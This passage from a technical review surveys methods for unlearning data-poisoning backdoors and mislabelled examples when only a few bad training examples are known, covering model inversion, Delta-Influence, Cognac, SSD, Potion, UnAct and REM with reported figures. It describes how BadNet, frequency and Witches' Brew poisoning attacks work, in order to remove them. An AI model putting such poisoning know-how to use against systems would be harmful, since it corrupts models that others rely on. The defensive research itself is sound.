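With correct labels, 3% of the targets were enough for complete healing. The label "not a 2" worked almost as well, presumably because the classifier had already learned from thousands of uncrossed sevens, so 7 was its next most likely label for a crossed one. This label would be less reliable for a backdoor placed on all kinds of images, where ruling out "airplane" leaves nine other classes.

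After plain deletion, the classifier misread nearly every crossed seven, scoring almost 70 points below its reference. The result was just as poor when every target was known, so the small known set was not the cause. The measure counts only the answer 7, so it doesn't show whether the classifier still answered 2 or gave another wrong digit. The reference has no stable answer on crossed sevens, but that hardly explains so large a gap.

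### How the result depends on the known set and the losses

Yoon and colleagues ran an experiment with correctly labelled crossed sevens, aiming to make the classifier stop classifying them as sevens. They varied the size of the known set down to a single image. The original classifier classified 98.54% of crossed sevens as sevens, and the reference for "not a 7" classified none of them that way.

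| Targets known | Crossed sevens still read as 7 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.04% |
| 30% | 3.80% |
| 10% | 4.96% |
| 3% | 11.68% |
| one image | 20.44% |

One known image was enough to remove about four fifths of the ability. By comparison, training from scratch with 3% of the crossed sevens labelled "not a 7" and the rest labelled as usual left the figure at 99.27%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the rise down the table to the filter, which missed more of the generated crossed sevens when it had fewer real ones to compare them with. The missed images stayed in the fine-tuning data, labelled as sevens. The other intentions showed no such trend. For untrained outputs with 3% known, the paper has two different figures, 52.9% and 73.72%, so single values for that intention deserve little weight.

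An ablation on the mislabelled sevens, with correct labels supplied, shows what three of the losses contribute.

| Losses in use, besides the basic ones | Crossed sevens correct | Other images correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| target statistics | 98.1% | 93.9% |
| target statistics and augmentation | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| all three | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Without the target-statistics loss, the method did not fix the fault, probably because the generator produced too few crossed sevens to relabel. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this loss accounts for most of the gain and that the method can work without batch normalisation. This is right for healing but too generous for utility, since adding the target loss alone lowered accuracy on the other images by 4.6 points, and the stored averages recovered most of that drop. They also erased the class of nines from networks with other kinds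 of normalisation, with 3% of the nines known. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99.31% to 97.76% with layer normalisation, which most transformers use or adapt, and from 99.11% to 96.35% with instance normalisation, compared with a drop of 0.91 points with batch normalisation.

Colour photographs are harder to imitate than handwritten digits. Yoon and colleagues tried to erase all trucks from a CIFAR-10 classifier when 3% of the truck images were known. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 92.7% to 89.7% with "not a truck", 86.9% with untrained outputs and 86.4% with plain deletion. Recognition of trucks fell from 96.3% to below 5% in each case. They suggest that the quality and variety of the generated images may explain the lost accuracy. Trucks also have their own label, so the experiment gives little evidence about finding a hidden subgroup, and the paper doesn't test that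 on colour photographs.

The choice of intention also affects privacy. With 3% of the correctly labelled crossed sevens known, a membership inference attack succeeded on 32.5% of them after relearning with untrained outputs, on 85.0% after plain deletion and on all of them after "not a 7". But relearning with untrained outputs also makes the classifier's second-to-last layer respond to the erased images with unusually small values (an average norm of 4.1, against 18.0 for other images). Yoon and colleagues warn that an attacker could search for inputs with this property to recover images like the erased ones.

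### Does it beat methods that know every target?

Yoon and colleagues claim that their inversion method, given only some of the targets, can outperform leading unlearning methods given all of them. On the mislabelled sevens, it reached 99.7% and 100.0% with 3% of the targets. The three methods it was compared with had almost unrestricted access to the training data and reached 91.0% (Bad Teacher), 48.6% (Neutralized, a form of two-stage retraining) and 0.9% (Fisher, which perturbs the weights).

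Those two figures come from the "not a 2" and correct-label intentions, which both use information the rival methods did not have. The rivals received images to forget but no indication of what was wrong with them, whereas "not a 2" specifies that the present answer is wrong, and correct labels supply the right one. A developer who knew every target and had the training data could relabel the crossed sevens and retrain, which is how Yoon and colleagues obtained the reference that scored 100.0%.

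The comparison is fairer under plain deletion, which uses no extra information. There the inversion method scored 5.6% and Neutralized scored 48.6%, against a reference of 74.5% for both, although Neutralized's result varied widely between runs. On the trucks, Neutralized and Bad Teacher kept 92.9% and 90.3% accuracy on the other classes, while the inversion method kept at most 89.7%. So the claim holds for correcting wrong labels, but not for unlearning in general.

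This may not matter much to a developer, because anyone who has noticed that the model classifies crossed sevens as twos already has the extra information that 2 is the wrong answer. The ranking is less useful than the finding that about 15 examples, with no training data, can repair almost the whole fault.

Later work has also used inversion when the whole forget set is known. *CovarNav* does this to generate substitutes for the training data, so that relabelling the forgotten images does less damage to the model's other outputs. This replaces the missing clean data but doesn't recover missing examples of what should be forgotten.

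### Erasing a class with none of its images

GFOES, which Song and colleagues designed for developers who have none of the data to be forgotten, also uses a generator. Yoon's generator is designed to imitate the lost images, whereas the GFOES generator is designed to make images unlike them, to break the link between the unwanted label and what it used to mean.

The generator's loss has two parts:

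L = λ · 1/L_max + (1 − λ) · L_min

L_max is the original model's loss on the generated images under the unwanted label, which should be high. L_min is the loss on the few retained images after a trial round of fine-tuning, which should stay low. Taking the reciprocal of L_max stops that term from growing without bound. The method adjusts the weight λ during training.

With 5% of CIFAR-10 available, GFOES reduced accuracy on one chosen class from 85.82% to 0.00% and accuracy on the others from 90.23% to 86.35%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other classes fell from 71.47% to 66.34%. Yoon's method left 27.51% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, but Song and colleagues had to give it random noise instead of the known targets it was designed to use, so the comparison is weak.

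GFOES could not repair the crossed sevens because they share the label 2 with the genuine twos, so erasing "2" would remove both.

### Searching the training data with influence functions

A developer who still has the training data can look for the bad examples directly. Influence functions offer one way to do this, by estimating how much each training example contributes to a particular answer. For a training example zᵢ and a test example z,

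Infl(zᵢ, z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

∇L(zᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on zᵢ with respect to the model's weights, so it describes how training on zᵢ moves them. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how easily the weights can move in each direction. The product with ∇L(z) estimates whether the move lowers the loss on z. A high score means zᵢ supports z's label. The score approximates cross-influence without training more models.

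*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to trace a wrong answer back to the poison that caused it. The paper prints the formula with a minus sign in front, but its description of the scores' behaviour matches the version above. Inverting H exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the method uses an approximation called EK-FAC.

Raw influence scores are poor at detecting poisoned examples. In one test on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues flagged every training image whose EK-FAC score passed a threshold. They caught all 500 poisoned images, but they flagged roughly 17,000 of the dataset's 50,000 images in total, so only 2.9% of the flagged images were poisoned.

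Delta-Influence starts from one test image that the model gets wrong because of the poison, and measures how the scores change when the developer alters that image.

1. Give the image a random label and apply an ordinary alteration, such as a blur, a rotation or a change of colour.
2. Compute the change in every training example's score, ΔInfl(i, j) = Infl(zᵢ, g_j(z)) − Infl(zᵢ, z), where g_j is the j-th alteration.
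3. Repeat with other labels and alterations, n_b times in all.
4. Flag zᵢ as poisoned if the change in its score, ΔInfl(i, j), is below a negative threshold τ in more than n_b − n_tol of the trials, where n_tol is a small tolerance.
5. Unlearn the flagged examples, for instance by retraining without them.

Suppose the test image shows a truck with a trigger that makes the model answer "airplane". Every poisoned training image supports that answer. If the developer relabels the truck as a frog, the poisoned images count against the new label, so their scores drop sharply. The scores of most clean images change little or in no consistent direction. Some clean images' scores drop by chance in one trial, but few drop in nearly all trials, so the method combines many weak tests.

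Both kinds of change are necessary. With new labels alone, the method still found almost all the images with a trigger but also flagged more clean ones. With altered images alone, it found only 26.4% of the poison from one attack on CIFAR-10, while the full method found all of it.

### How well the search worked

Li and colleagues tested three attacks. BadNet adds a small patch to the corner of an image and changes the image's label. The frequency trigger also changes the label but spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew leaves the labels correct and adds faint patterns designed to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other figures.

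| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Share found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | about 3,300 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | about 2,300 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | about 2,800 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | about 4,200 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | about 600 |
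| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | about 3,600 |

Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases. With the closest competing detectors, retraining did so in three. Retraining works here because the search first raises the discovery rate, which reached nearly 100% for the two attacks with a trigger.

Most of the flagged images were clean, yet deleting them did little harm. A classifier can do without 3,000 ordinary photographs out of 50,000, but a hundred missed images may be enough to preserve a backdoor, so it makes sense to flag too many. Deleting clean images would do more harm if they came from a small group, such as the only photographs of a rare bird.

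False alarms affect the choice of unlearning method. Retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining data worked well despite them. Scrub and selective synaptic dampening removed the poison but lost accuracy, because they try to unlearn everything in the known set, which here was mostly clean images. Bad Teacher failed to remove the poison.

Using more than one affected input can reduce the false alarms. On Imagenette with the corner patch, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49.0% with one test image to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten. Test accuracy after retraining was nearly the same in all three cases (79.7%, 80.0% and 79.9%).

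Li and colleagues consider the corner patch fairly easy to unlearn even when some of the poison remains, and recommend the frequency trigger as a harder benchmark. Goel and colleagues, however, found that removing 80% of the images with white pixels was not enough. The number of images left over may explain the apparent conflict. On CIFAR-100, 125 images were enough to plant the frequency trigger, but the patch needed more, and Li and colleagues used 350. A patch that takes more images to plant should also need more leftover images to survive unlearning.

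Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the search found less than a fifth of the poisoned images, but deleting those was enough to stop the attack. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. Only a few of the poisoned images made the attack work, and those were the ones that strongly influenced the affected test image. This is encouraging for a developer, but the attack has only one target, the image from which the search began, so the result doesn't show whether the repair would work on other inputs.

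### Starting from a training example instead

Delta-Influence starts from an observed wrong answer by the model, whereas few-shot unlearning normally starts from a few bad training examples. Li and colleagues tested whether Delta-Influence could start from a known poisoned training image instead, using the Witches' Brew poisoning attack.

| Dataset | Starting point | Poison found | Attack success after retraining |
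|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | affected test image | 19.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | poisoned training image | 8.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | affected test image | 62.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | poisoned training image | 84.0% | 0% |

They attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the link between any two poisoned images being weak compared with the combined effect of all of them on the target. Another likely reason is that poisoned images in Witches' Brew carry their correct labels, so the model's answer on one of them is not an error that could be traced back to the others.

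Li and colleagues say that a training image also works as a starting point for the patch and the frequency trigger, where the same pattern appears in training and in use. They advise against relying on this because a developer seldom knows what kind of attack took place. The advice is sound and often easy to follow. Someone who has 15 crossed sevens labelled 2 can write a new crossed seven, check that the classifier misreads it, and start the search there. The known training examples don't help in this way when the pattern is invisible or the attack targets a single unknown image.

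### Following the links in a graph

Some data contain explicit links between examples, which offer another way to find the unknown bad examples from the known ones. A graph neural network makes predictions about items, called nodes, that are joined by edges, such as research papers joined by citations. In each layer, a node takes in features from its neighbours, so a network with n layers can spread the effect of a bad node at most n edges away.

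*A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to narrow the search. Its method, Cognac, inverts the features of the known bad nodes, runs the network again and selects the nearby nodes whose outputs change most. It then alternates between two kinds of training.

The contrastive step changes how the network represents the selected nodes. If z_v represents a selected node, z_p one of its neighbours outside the known set and z_n a known bad node, the loss is

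ℓ = −log σ(z_v · z_p) − log σ(−z_v · z_n)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising this loss brings the selected node closer to its ordinary neighbours and pushes it away from the known bad one.

The other step combines gradient ascent on the known bad labels with ordinary gradient descent on the remaining data. That data may still contain undiscovered bad nodes, so descent could strengthen the behaviour again. Cognac therefore balances the two with separate optimisers and learning rates, usually with a lower rate for ascent.

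Kolipaka and colleagues tested Cognac on ten datasets of citations, co-authorships and joint purchases, after either swapping labels between two classes or adding false edges between them. They report that Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy with only 5% of the manipulated nodes or edges known, and often did better than retraining. On the largest dataset, with about 170,000 nodes, it beat retraining by more than 10 points. Four existing methods for graphs did not consistently repair the damage even when all the manipulated nodes or edges were known.

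An ablation shows how much each step contributes on a co-authorship network (CS) and a citation network (Cora). "Affected" means test nodes in the two manipulated classes.

| Model | CS, affected | CS, other | Cora, affected | Cora, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.3% | 89.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Trained on fully correct data | 90.1% | 90.0% | 71.1% | 60.7% |
| Contrastive step alone | 47.2% | 89.8% | 42.1% | 60.5% |
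| Ascent and descent alone | 67.2% | 86.6% | 59.9% | 61.3% |
| Cognac | 79.3% | 82.3% | 75.5% | 56.6% |

The contrastive step had little effect or did some harm by itself, but combined with ascent and descent it added 12 to 16 points on the affected classes. Kolipaka and colleagues note that Cognac can surpass a model trained on correct data, as it does here on Cora. However, its accuracy on the other classes was about four points lower than that model's, so its advantage may come partly from assigning too many nodes to the two affected classes. In a separate comparison, averaged over all discovery rates, utility fell less with swapped labels, by 0.4 points on CS and 2.9 on Cora.

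Cognac adjusts a neighbourhood that probably includes some of the missing bad nodes, but it does not list them. This relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Kolipaka and colleagues tested Cognac mainly on graphs with this property and left other graphs to future work. They also require the known set to be representative of the full set. Ordinary photographs are not linked to one another, so the method cannot be applied to them directly.

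### When the rest cannot be found

Goel and colleagues argue that finding the other bad examples may be impossible in the cases that matter most. Detecting them requires learning a rule that separates bad examples from clean ones, with the known set as training data. According to learning theory, the difficulty depends mainly on the size of the known set, the number of dimensions in the data and the complexity of the rule. The problem is easy when the known set is large and the manipulation is obvious and involves few dimensions, but existing lower bounds suggest that it can be impossible when the known set is small and the manipulation is well hidden in many dimensions.

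They give the example of 500 known poisoned images from CIFAR-10, each consisting of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose the developer also picks 500 clean images and looks for a flat boundary between the two groups. With 1,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, such a boundary exists for practically every way of dividing them, including random ones. A boundary that separates the known examples perfectly is therefore no evidence that it will recognise the next poisoned image. Fifteen known examples would constrain the boundary even less.

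The bounds describe the worst case for someone who has to learn the rule from the examples alone. The methods that succeeded used additional information. Yoon's filter and Delta-Influence both use the faulty model, which has already learned to respond to the manipulation. An auditor may not be able to see a pattern, but if it changes the model's answers, it must leave some trace in the model's features or gradients. Cognac also uses the edges of the graph. These results show that the missing examples can sometimes be recovered, but the limit that Goel and colleagues describe still holds.

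The extra information also has to connect the known examples with the missing ones, which isn't possible when the examples are random label errors. The same problem arises when an attacker has planted two unrelated triggers and all 15 known images contain the same one. A search from those images could find every other image with that trigger and still leave the second backdoor in place. For language models, developers can have another model write more examples of the behaviour, but those too would probably resemble the examples already found.

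## Weakening the weights that carry the behaviour

A developer who cannot find the other bad examples can still edit the model directly. Suppose a classifier stores the link between the white pixels and "airplane" in a small number of weights. It uses those weights for every image with the pixels, so a few known images may be enough to locate the weights. Weakening them should also remove the backdoor for images that nobody has found. The edit involves no further training, so the model cannot relearn the behaviour from undiscovered examples in the retain set.

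### Selective synaptic dampening

*Fast Machine Unlearning without Retraining through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) proposes selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known set than to the training data as a whole.

SSD takes its measure of importance from the Fisher information matrix, a standard description of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights. For a weight θᵢ and a set of examples X, the importance is

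F_X(i) = average over (x, y) in X of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the label y. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to compute for a large network. SSD uses only the diagonal, which has one number per weight and ignores how weights interact.

The update rule has two settings, a cut-off κ and a dampening constant λ:

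- if F_S(i) > κ · F_D(i), replace θᵢ with β · θᵢ, where β = min(λ · F_D(i) / F_S(i), 1)
- otherwise, leave θᵢ unchanged

The more a weight's importance is concentrated in the known set, the more the rule shrinks it. Here are three invented weights with κ = 10 and λ = 1.

| What the weight responds to | Value before | F_S | F_D | Ratio F_S / F_D | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the white pixels | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.002 | 200 | 0.004 |
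| edges in any image | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 3 | 0.50 |
| an unusual texture | −0.60 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 12 | −0.05 |

The rule almost deletes the first weight, which should disable the trigger. It leaves the second alone because the model needs it for all images. The third weight has nothing to do with the trigger, but its ratio is just above the cut-off, so the rule removes most of it even though the model uses it for some clean photographs. Schoepf and Foster believe that mistakes of this kind cause most of SSD's loss of accuracy.

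The undiscovered poison in the training data D does little to protect the trigger, because F_D is an average over the whole dataset and the poison raises it only slightly. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and a weight matters equally to all 500 and not at all to the rest. Its importance over D is then a hundredth of its importance over the known poisoned images, so the ratio is 100 whether the developer knows 500 of them or 50. Measured ratios may differ from this figure because they also depend on how the software groups images into batches.

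### Why SSD removed the trigger but not the label confusion

On the benchmark by Goel and colleagues, SSD needed only 50 known poisoned images, 10% of the total, to remove the white-pixel backdoor. It took under two minutes, compared with about 50 minutes for retraining. It also worked on the PCam tissue images when only a small share of the poisoned images was known.

The repair reduced retain accuracy by an average of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100 across all discovery rates. On the swapped labels, SSD did not improve corrected accuracy but still reduced retain accuracy by 1.63 and 5.43 points.

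Goel and colleagues suggest that a few weights carry the trigger, while the confusion between two classes is spread over many. When they compared the importance ratios of all the weights, a few outliers had ratios of around 800 with the poison, but none reached 200 with the swapped labels. This makes sense because a weight that links white pixels to "airplane" has little other use, whereas the weights that confuse cats with dogs are probably the same ones that recognise cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues point out that an older defence against backdoors, pruning a small subset of weights, relies on the same property.

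They say the ratios confirm their hypothesis, which is a little strong, because the ratios also depend on how many images are affected. On CIFAR-10 the swapped labels covered 10% of the images, so a weight used only by those images would have a ratio of about 10 by the calculation above, compared with 100 for the trigger. The number of affected images alone can't explain SSD's failure, however, because SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where each manipulation covered 1% of the images.

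SSD is also very sensitive to its settings. For each result, Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of κ and λ and picked the one with the highest average of accuracy on validation images and the share of known images whose classification changed. Schoepf and Foster point out that some of those classifications should not change. About a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images were of airplanes to begin with, so their label was correct and a repaired model should still answer "airplane". Counting every changed classification as a success favours settings that damage the model until it misclassifies real airplanes. They suspect that this caused some of SSD's worst results, where accuracy dropped by as much as 20 points.

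### Potion: widening the edit until the trigger fails

Potion, the method that Schoepf and Foster developed from SSD, changes both the measure of importance and the way the cut-off is chosen.

SSD's ratio is fragile because F_D is in the denominator. If a noisy estimate puts F_D close to zero, an ordinary weight can appear to matter almost exclusively to the known set. Potion builds on *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024), a variant of SSD from the same research group that needs no labels. The variant measures how sensitive the size of the model's output f(x) is to each weight:

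Ω_X(i) = average over x in X of |∂ ‖f(x)‖ʷ / ∂θᵢ|, with w = 2

Potion uses w = 1 because squaring the norm produces more extreme importances. In a small simulation with random outputs, Schoepf and Foster found that both lower and higher values of w gave more extreme importances than w = 1.

Potion then searches for the cut-off.

1. Compute every weight's importance for S and for D, once.
2. Set the cut-off so high that only the weights with the most extreme ratios pass it.
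3. Shrink those weights in a copy of the original model, and measure how often the copy still gives the known images their training label.
4. If that accuracy is above 20% of its original value, lower the cut-off slightly and repeat step 3 on a fresh copy.
5. Keep the first copy whose accuracy on the known set falls below the limit.

The cut-off is a percentile of the ratios, p = 100 − log(1 + 100s), where s starts at 25 · |S| / |D| and grows by 10% each round. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining on the same hardware.

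The search works because a trigger tends to fail suddenly. As the edit widens, accuracy on the known set stays high and then collapses. Accuracy on the retain set would be a poor guide because the undiscovered poison in it also has wrong labels, so a successful repair lowers accuracy on those images, and the developer can't tell that drop from real damage. The 20% limit allows for known images whose labels were correct all along. With a limit below about 10%, the search damages the model by changing correct answers, and with a limit of 50% or more, it can stop before the trigger is gone.

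Schoepf and Foster repeated the trigger tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. They added a harder test in which the developer knows only one of the poisoned images. The table gives their averages, with healing measured relative to a model retrained without the poisoned images.

| Method | Healed, 10–100% known | Accuracy change | Healed, one image known | Accuracy change |
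|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0.0 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Retraining | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% | +0.1 |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.5% | −3.8 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Loss-free variant with Potion's search | 92.5% | −2.6 | 60.6% | −5.9 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |

The search alone improved SSD's healing and reduced the damage, even though it tunes less thoroughly than the 50-way comparison it replaced. In the one-image test, SSD had no effect with either method of choosing the cut-off, so Potion's success there also depends on its measure of importance.

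With a single known image, accuracy on the known set can only be 0% or 100%. The search stops as soon as the model's answer for that image changes, even if the trigger still works on many others. Schoepf and Foster's tests of different step sizes support this explanation. When s grew by only 1% a round, Potion healed 50.1% of the poison. When s doubled each round, the search overshot further and healed 80.6%, while the accuracy loss rose only from 0.9 to 1.9 points. The remaining failures are a generalisation gap, since the edit had already changed the model's answer for the known image. Standard deviations across settings were around 15 points for these one-image results.

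### Which behaviours sit in few weights

Potion also worked on vision transformers without any change to its settings. Schoepf and Foster tested three triggers: a patch in a fixed corner, a patch in a randomly chosen corner, and a faint wave pattern over the whole image.

| Data and trigger | No unlearning | Retraining | Potion | Potion, one image known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% | 72.2% |
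| Imagenette, moving patch | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% | no effect |
| Imagenette, wave pattern | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% | 23.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), fixed patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% | 38.3% |

The wave pattern was harder to remove than the fixed patch, even though it is just as regular, with the same pattern and label on every poisoned image. Schoepf and Foster suggest that a network can separate a patch from the rest of the image more easily than it can separate waves, which mix with the whole image. So a behaviour may need to be regular to sit in few weights, but regularity doesn't seem to be enough. Removing the moving patch failed only in the one-image test, presumably because one image shows the patch in just one of the four corners.

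Schoepf and Foster did not test Potion on label errors, reasoning that a model memorises each mislabelled image separately. That is true of random errors but less true of the swapped cat and dog labels, which also affected how the model classified new images when there were enough of them.

Schoepf and colleagues later ran those tests and found that Potion failed badly on the less regular tasks. They explain that Potion assumes a small, concentrated set of weights holds the behaviour, but random errors have nothing in common that would concentrate them in the same weights. The search probably makes the damage worse. If no small group of weights controls the model's answers on the known images, accuracy on those images doesn't collapse early, so the search keeps widening the edit until the whole model fails. Averaged over the trigger, swapped labels and random errors, Potion reduced the clean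 accuracy of a half-sized ResNet-9 from 89.94% to 53.06%, and its combined score for healing and utility was about half of REM's.

### UnAct: removing a class from a few of its images

*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) aims to erase an entire class from a network using only a few of that class's images. It runs the images through the network, finds the units that respond most strongly, and weakens them. It doesn't use gradients, labels or any other training data.

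In a ResNet-18, an image classifier, UnAct edits the last block of layers, whose 512 channels feed directly into the final classification step. Each channel's score is its average activation on the known images. UnAct selects the channels with the highest scores, multiplies their incoming and outgoing weights by a factor between 0 and 1, then scores all the channels again and repeats. Weakened channels score lower, so later rounds mostly select new ones. On CIFAR-10, UnAct weakens about 6 channels a round for 20 rounds, using a factor of 0.01.

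This procedure fixes the size of the edit in advance. With SSD, the number of weights that pass the cut-off depends on importances estimated from the known images, and a handful of images can give a very poor estimate. Muizz and colleagues compared the methods by their distance from a model retrained without the class:

distance = |A_r − A_r*| + |A_f − A_f*|

A_r is accuracy on the classes to keep, A_f is accuracy on the class to forget, and an asterisk marks the retrained model's accuracy. A_f* was always zero. The table gives distances in percentage points, averaged over five classes. Each cell lists CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second.

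| Images known | SSD | Loss-free variant | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.85 / 33.79 | 84.34 / 18.97 | 1.72 / 12.19 |
| 5 | 89.85 / 46.14 | 67.07 / 0.44 | 0.21 / 1.37 |
| 10 | 77.02 / 45.57 | 39.40 / 0.39 | 0.19 / 1.24 |
| whole class | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.38 | 0.08 / 1.14 |

With few images, SSD either ruined the model's accuracy on other classes or barely removed the unwanted class, depending on the class. In the ResNet-18 runs, UnAct's accuracy on the other classes never fell more than 2.45 points below the retrained model's. The loss-free variant was better than UnAct on CIFAR-100 with five or more images, so UnAct's advantage is clearest on datasets with fewer classes.

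Using settings chosen for the whole class may have put SSD at a disadvantage, but its distance on CIFAR-10 with five images was still 87.47 when Muizz and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each number of images, with the retrained model as a guide. They did not test Potion, whose search was designed to choose a cut-off from incomplete data.

Their tuning results also show why SSD's cut-off is hard to choose in advance. With the whole class known, the best value was 8 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-20 (CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes) and 50 on CIFAR-100. One class makes up a tenth, a twentieth and a hundredth of these datasets, so weights used only by that class should have ratios of about 10, 20 and 100. The best cut-offs were all below these ratios, although 50 was the highest value Muizz and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, a cut-off of 12, just above the ratio, left the model practically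 unchanged. A developer who has found a few examples of a hidden behaviour doesn't know the size of the full set, so they can't use this calculation to choose the cut-off.

Fifty poisoned images were enough for SSD to remove a backdoor trigger on CIFAR-10, but with 50 images of a class, even the best cut-off left a distance of 65.45. A class shares many features with other classes, while the trigger's white pixels share none with anything else. This again fits the idea that the trigger sits in few weights.

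UnAct worked less well on a vision transformer, where a unit's average activation doesn't measure how much it contributes to the final answer. Muizz and colleagues therefore scored each unit by its direct contribution to the output for the unwanted class. With five images, the distance was 12.63, compared with at least 88.78 for SSD.

These distances are limited evidence of unlearning, because a model can get a low distance just by no longer predicting the unwanted class. Muizz and colleagues blocked the output for that class, which needs no images, and got distances of 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. UnAct's predictions matched the retrained model's on only 31.4% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.5% for SSD. All the ResNet-18 results come from a single training run per dataset, with settings chosen using the test images.

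UnAct is designed for whole classes and would probably damage the model if used against a backdoor. When a truck with white pixels makes the model answer "airplane", the most active late channels are likely to be those that represent airplanes. UnAct would weaken them, and the model would stop recognising real airplanes. SSD and Potion can avoid this mistake because they compare the known images with the rest of the training data, where clean photographs of airplanes show that the model needs the same weights.

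## Redirecting the behaviour into removable parameters

When a developer trains a model on the retain set to repair its other outputs, the model may relearn the behaviour from the undiscovered bad examples still in that set. Redirection methods allow this relearning but are designed to control where in the network it happens. The developer sets some parameters aside, trains the model so that the behaviour is stored in them, and then deletes them.

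### Example-tied dropout

The idea grew out of research on memorisation. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels on 10% of the images. For individual images, they then switched off the units that mattered most until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The units were scattered over many layers, which makes them hard to find afterwards, so Maini and colleagues chose in advance where memorised information should go.

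Example-tied dropout divides the channels of each layer into two groups. Each training image uses all the channels in the first group, the generalisation neurons, and a small random selection from the second group, the memorisation neurons. That selection stays the same for the image throughout training. After training, the developer switches off all the memorisation neurons.

To fit a picture of a cat labelled "chair", the network has to learn something specific to that picture. If the generalisation neurons changed to fit the label, training on thousands of other images would tend to reverse the change. Each memorisation neuron is used for fewer images, so the error can persist there more easily.

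The table shows accuracy before and after Maini and colleagues switched off the memorisation neurons. For mislabelled images, the figure is how often the network gave the wrong label it was trained on.

| Dataset | Mislabelled images given their wrong label | Correctly labelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
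| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The method works even at a discovery rate of zero, since this result didn't require finding any mislabelled images. Ordinary dropout, which switches off a new random set of units at each training step, still let the network fit 99.5% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10. Most of the images counted as correctly labelled that the network lost were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. The method can't distinguish a labelling error from an unusual example that is correctly labelled.

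*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar scheme to language models to isolate passages repeated in the training text. Each passage must activate the same removable neurons every time it appears, so the method needs identifiers that link the repetitions. The isolation worked less well when these identifiers were 50% noise.

Example-tied dropout does not remove a backdoor, because many images share the trigger and the generalisation neurons therefore learn it. Schoepf and colleagues found that the method had practically no effect on the backdoor, however much of the network they reserved for memorisation.

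### REM in four steps

Schoepf and colleagues built REM from this idea. The method starts after ordinary training, once the developer has found some bad examples. θ₁ denotes the original parameters and θ₂ the added ones.

1. **Expand.** Add randomly initialised channels to every layer.
2. **Remove.** Train θ₁ on the known set with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a bounded alternative to gradient ascent. Stop when θ₁ gives fewer than 20% of the known examples their training label.
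3. **Repair and redirect.** Train θ₁ and θ₂ together on all the training data, including the known bad examples with their wrong labels, while continuing to apply NPO to θ₁ on the known set.
4. **Drop.** Delete θ₂ and keep θ₁.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to ten passes through the data. If the repair brings accuracy on the known set back above 20%, the next pass begins with more removal. The 20% limit comes from Potion.

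In step 3, every training example passes through all of θ₁ and a random fifth of θ₂, set by a fixed list of active channels called a mask. Each example in the retain set has its own mask, as in example-tied dropout, but all the known bad examples share one. Those examples therefore repeatedly train the same channels, until these channels link the white pixels strongly to "airplane".

The removal has to come first. If the network already associates the white pixels with "airplane", its loss on the known examples is low without θ₂, so the new channels learn little.

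The loss for step 3 uses two ratios. For an example in the training data D, r_D is the loss of θ₁ and θ₂ together, divided by their loss before unlearning began. For an example in the known set S, r_S is the same ratio for θ₁ alone. With the setting used in all the tests, training minimises

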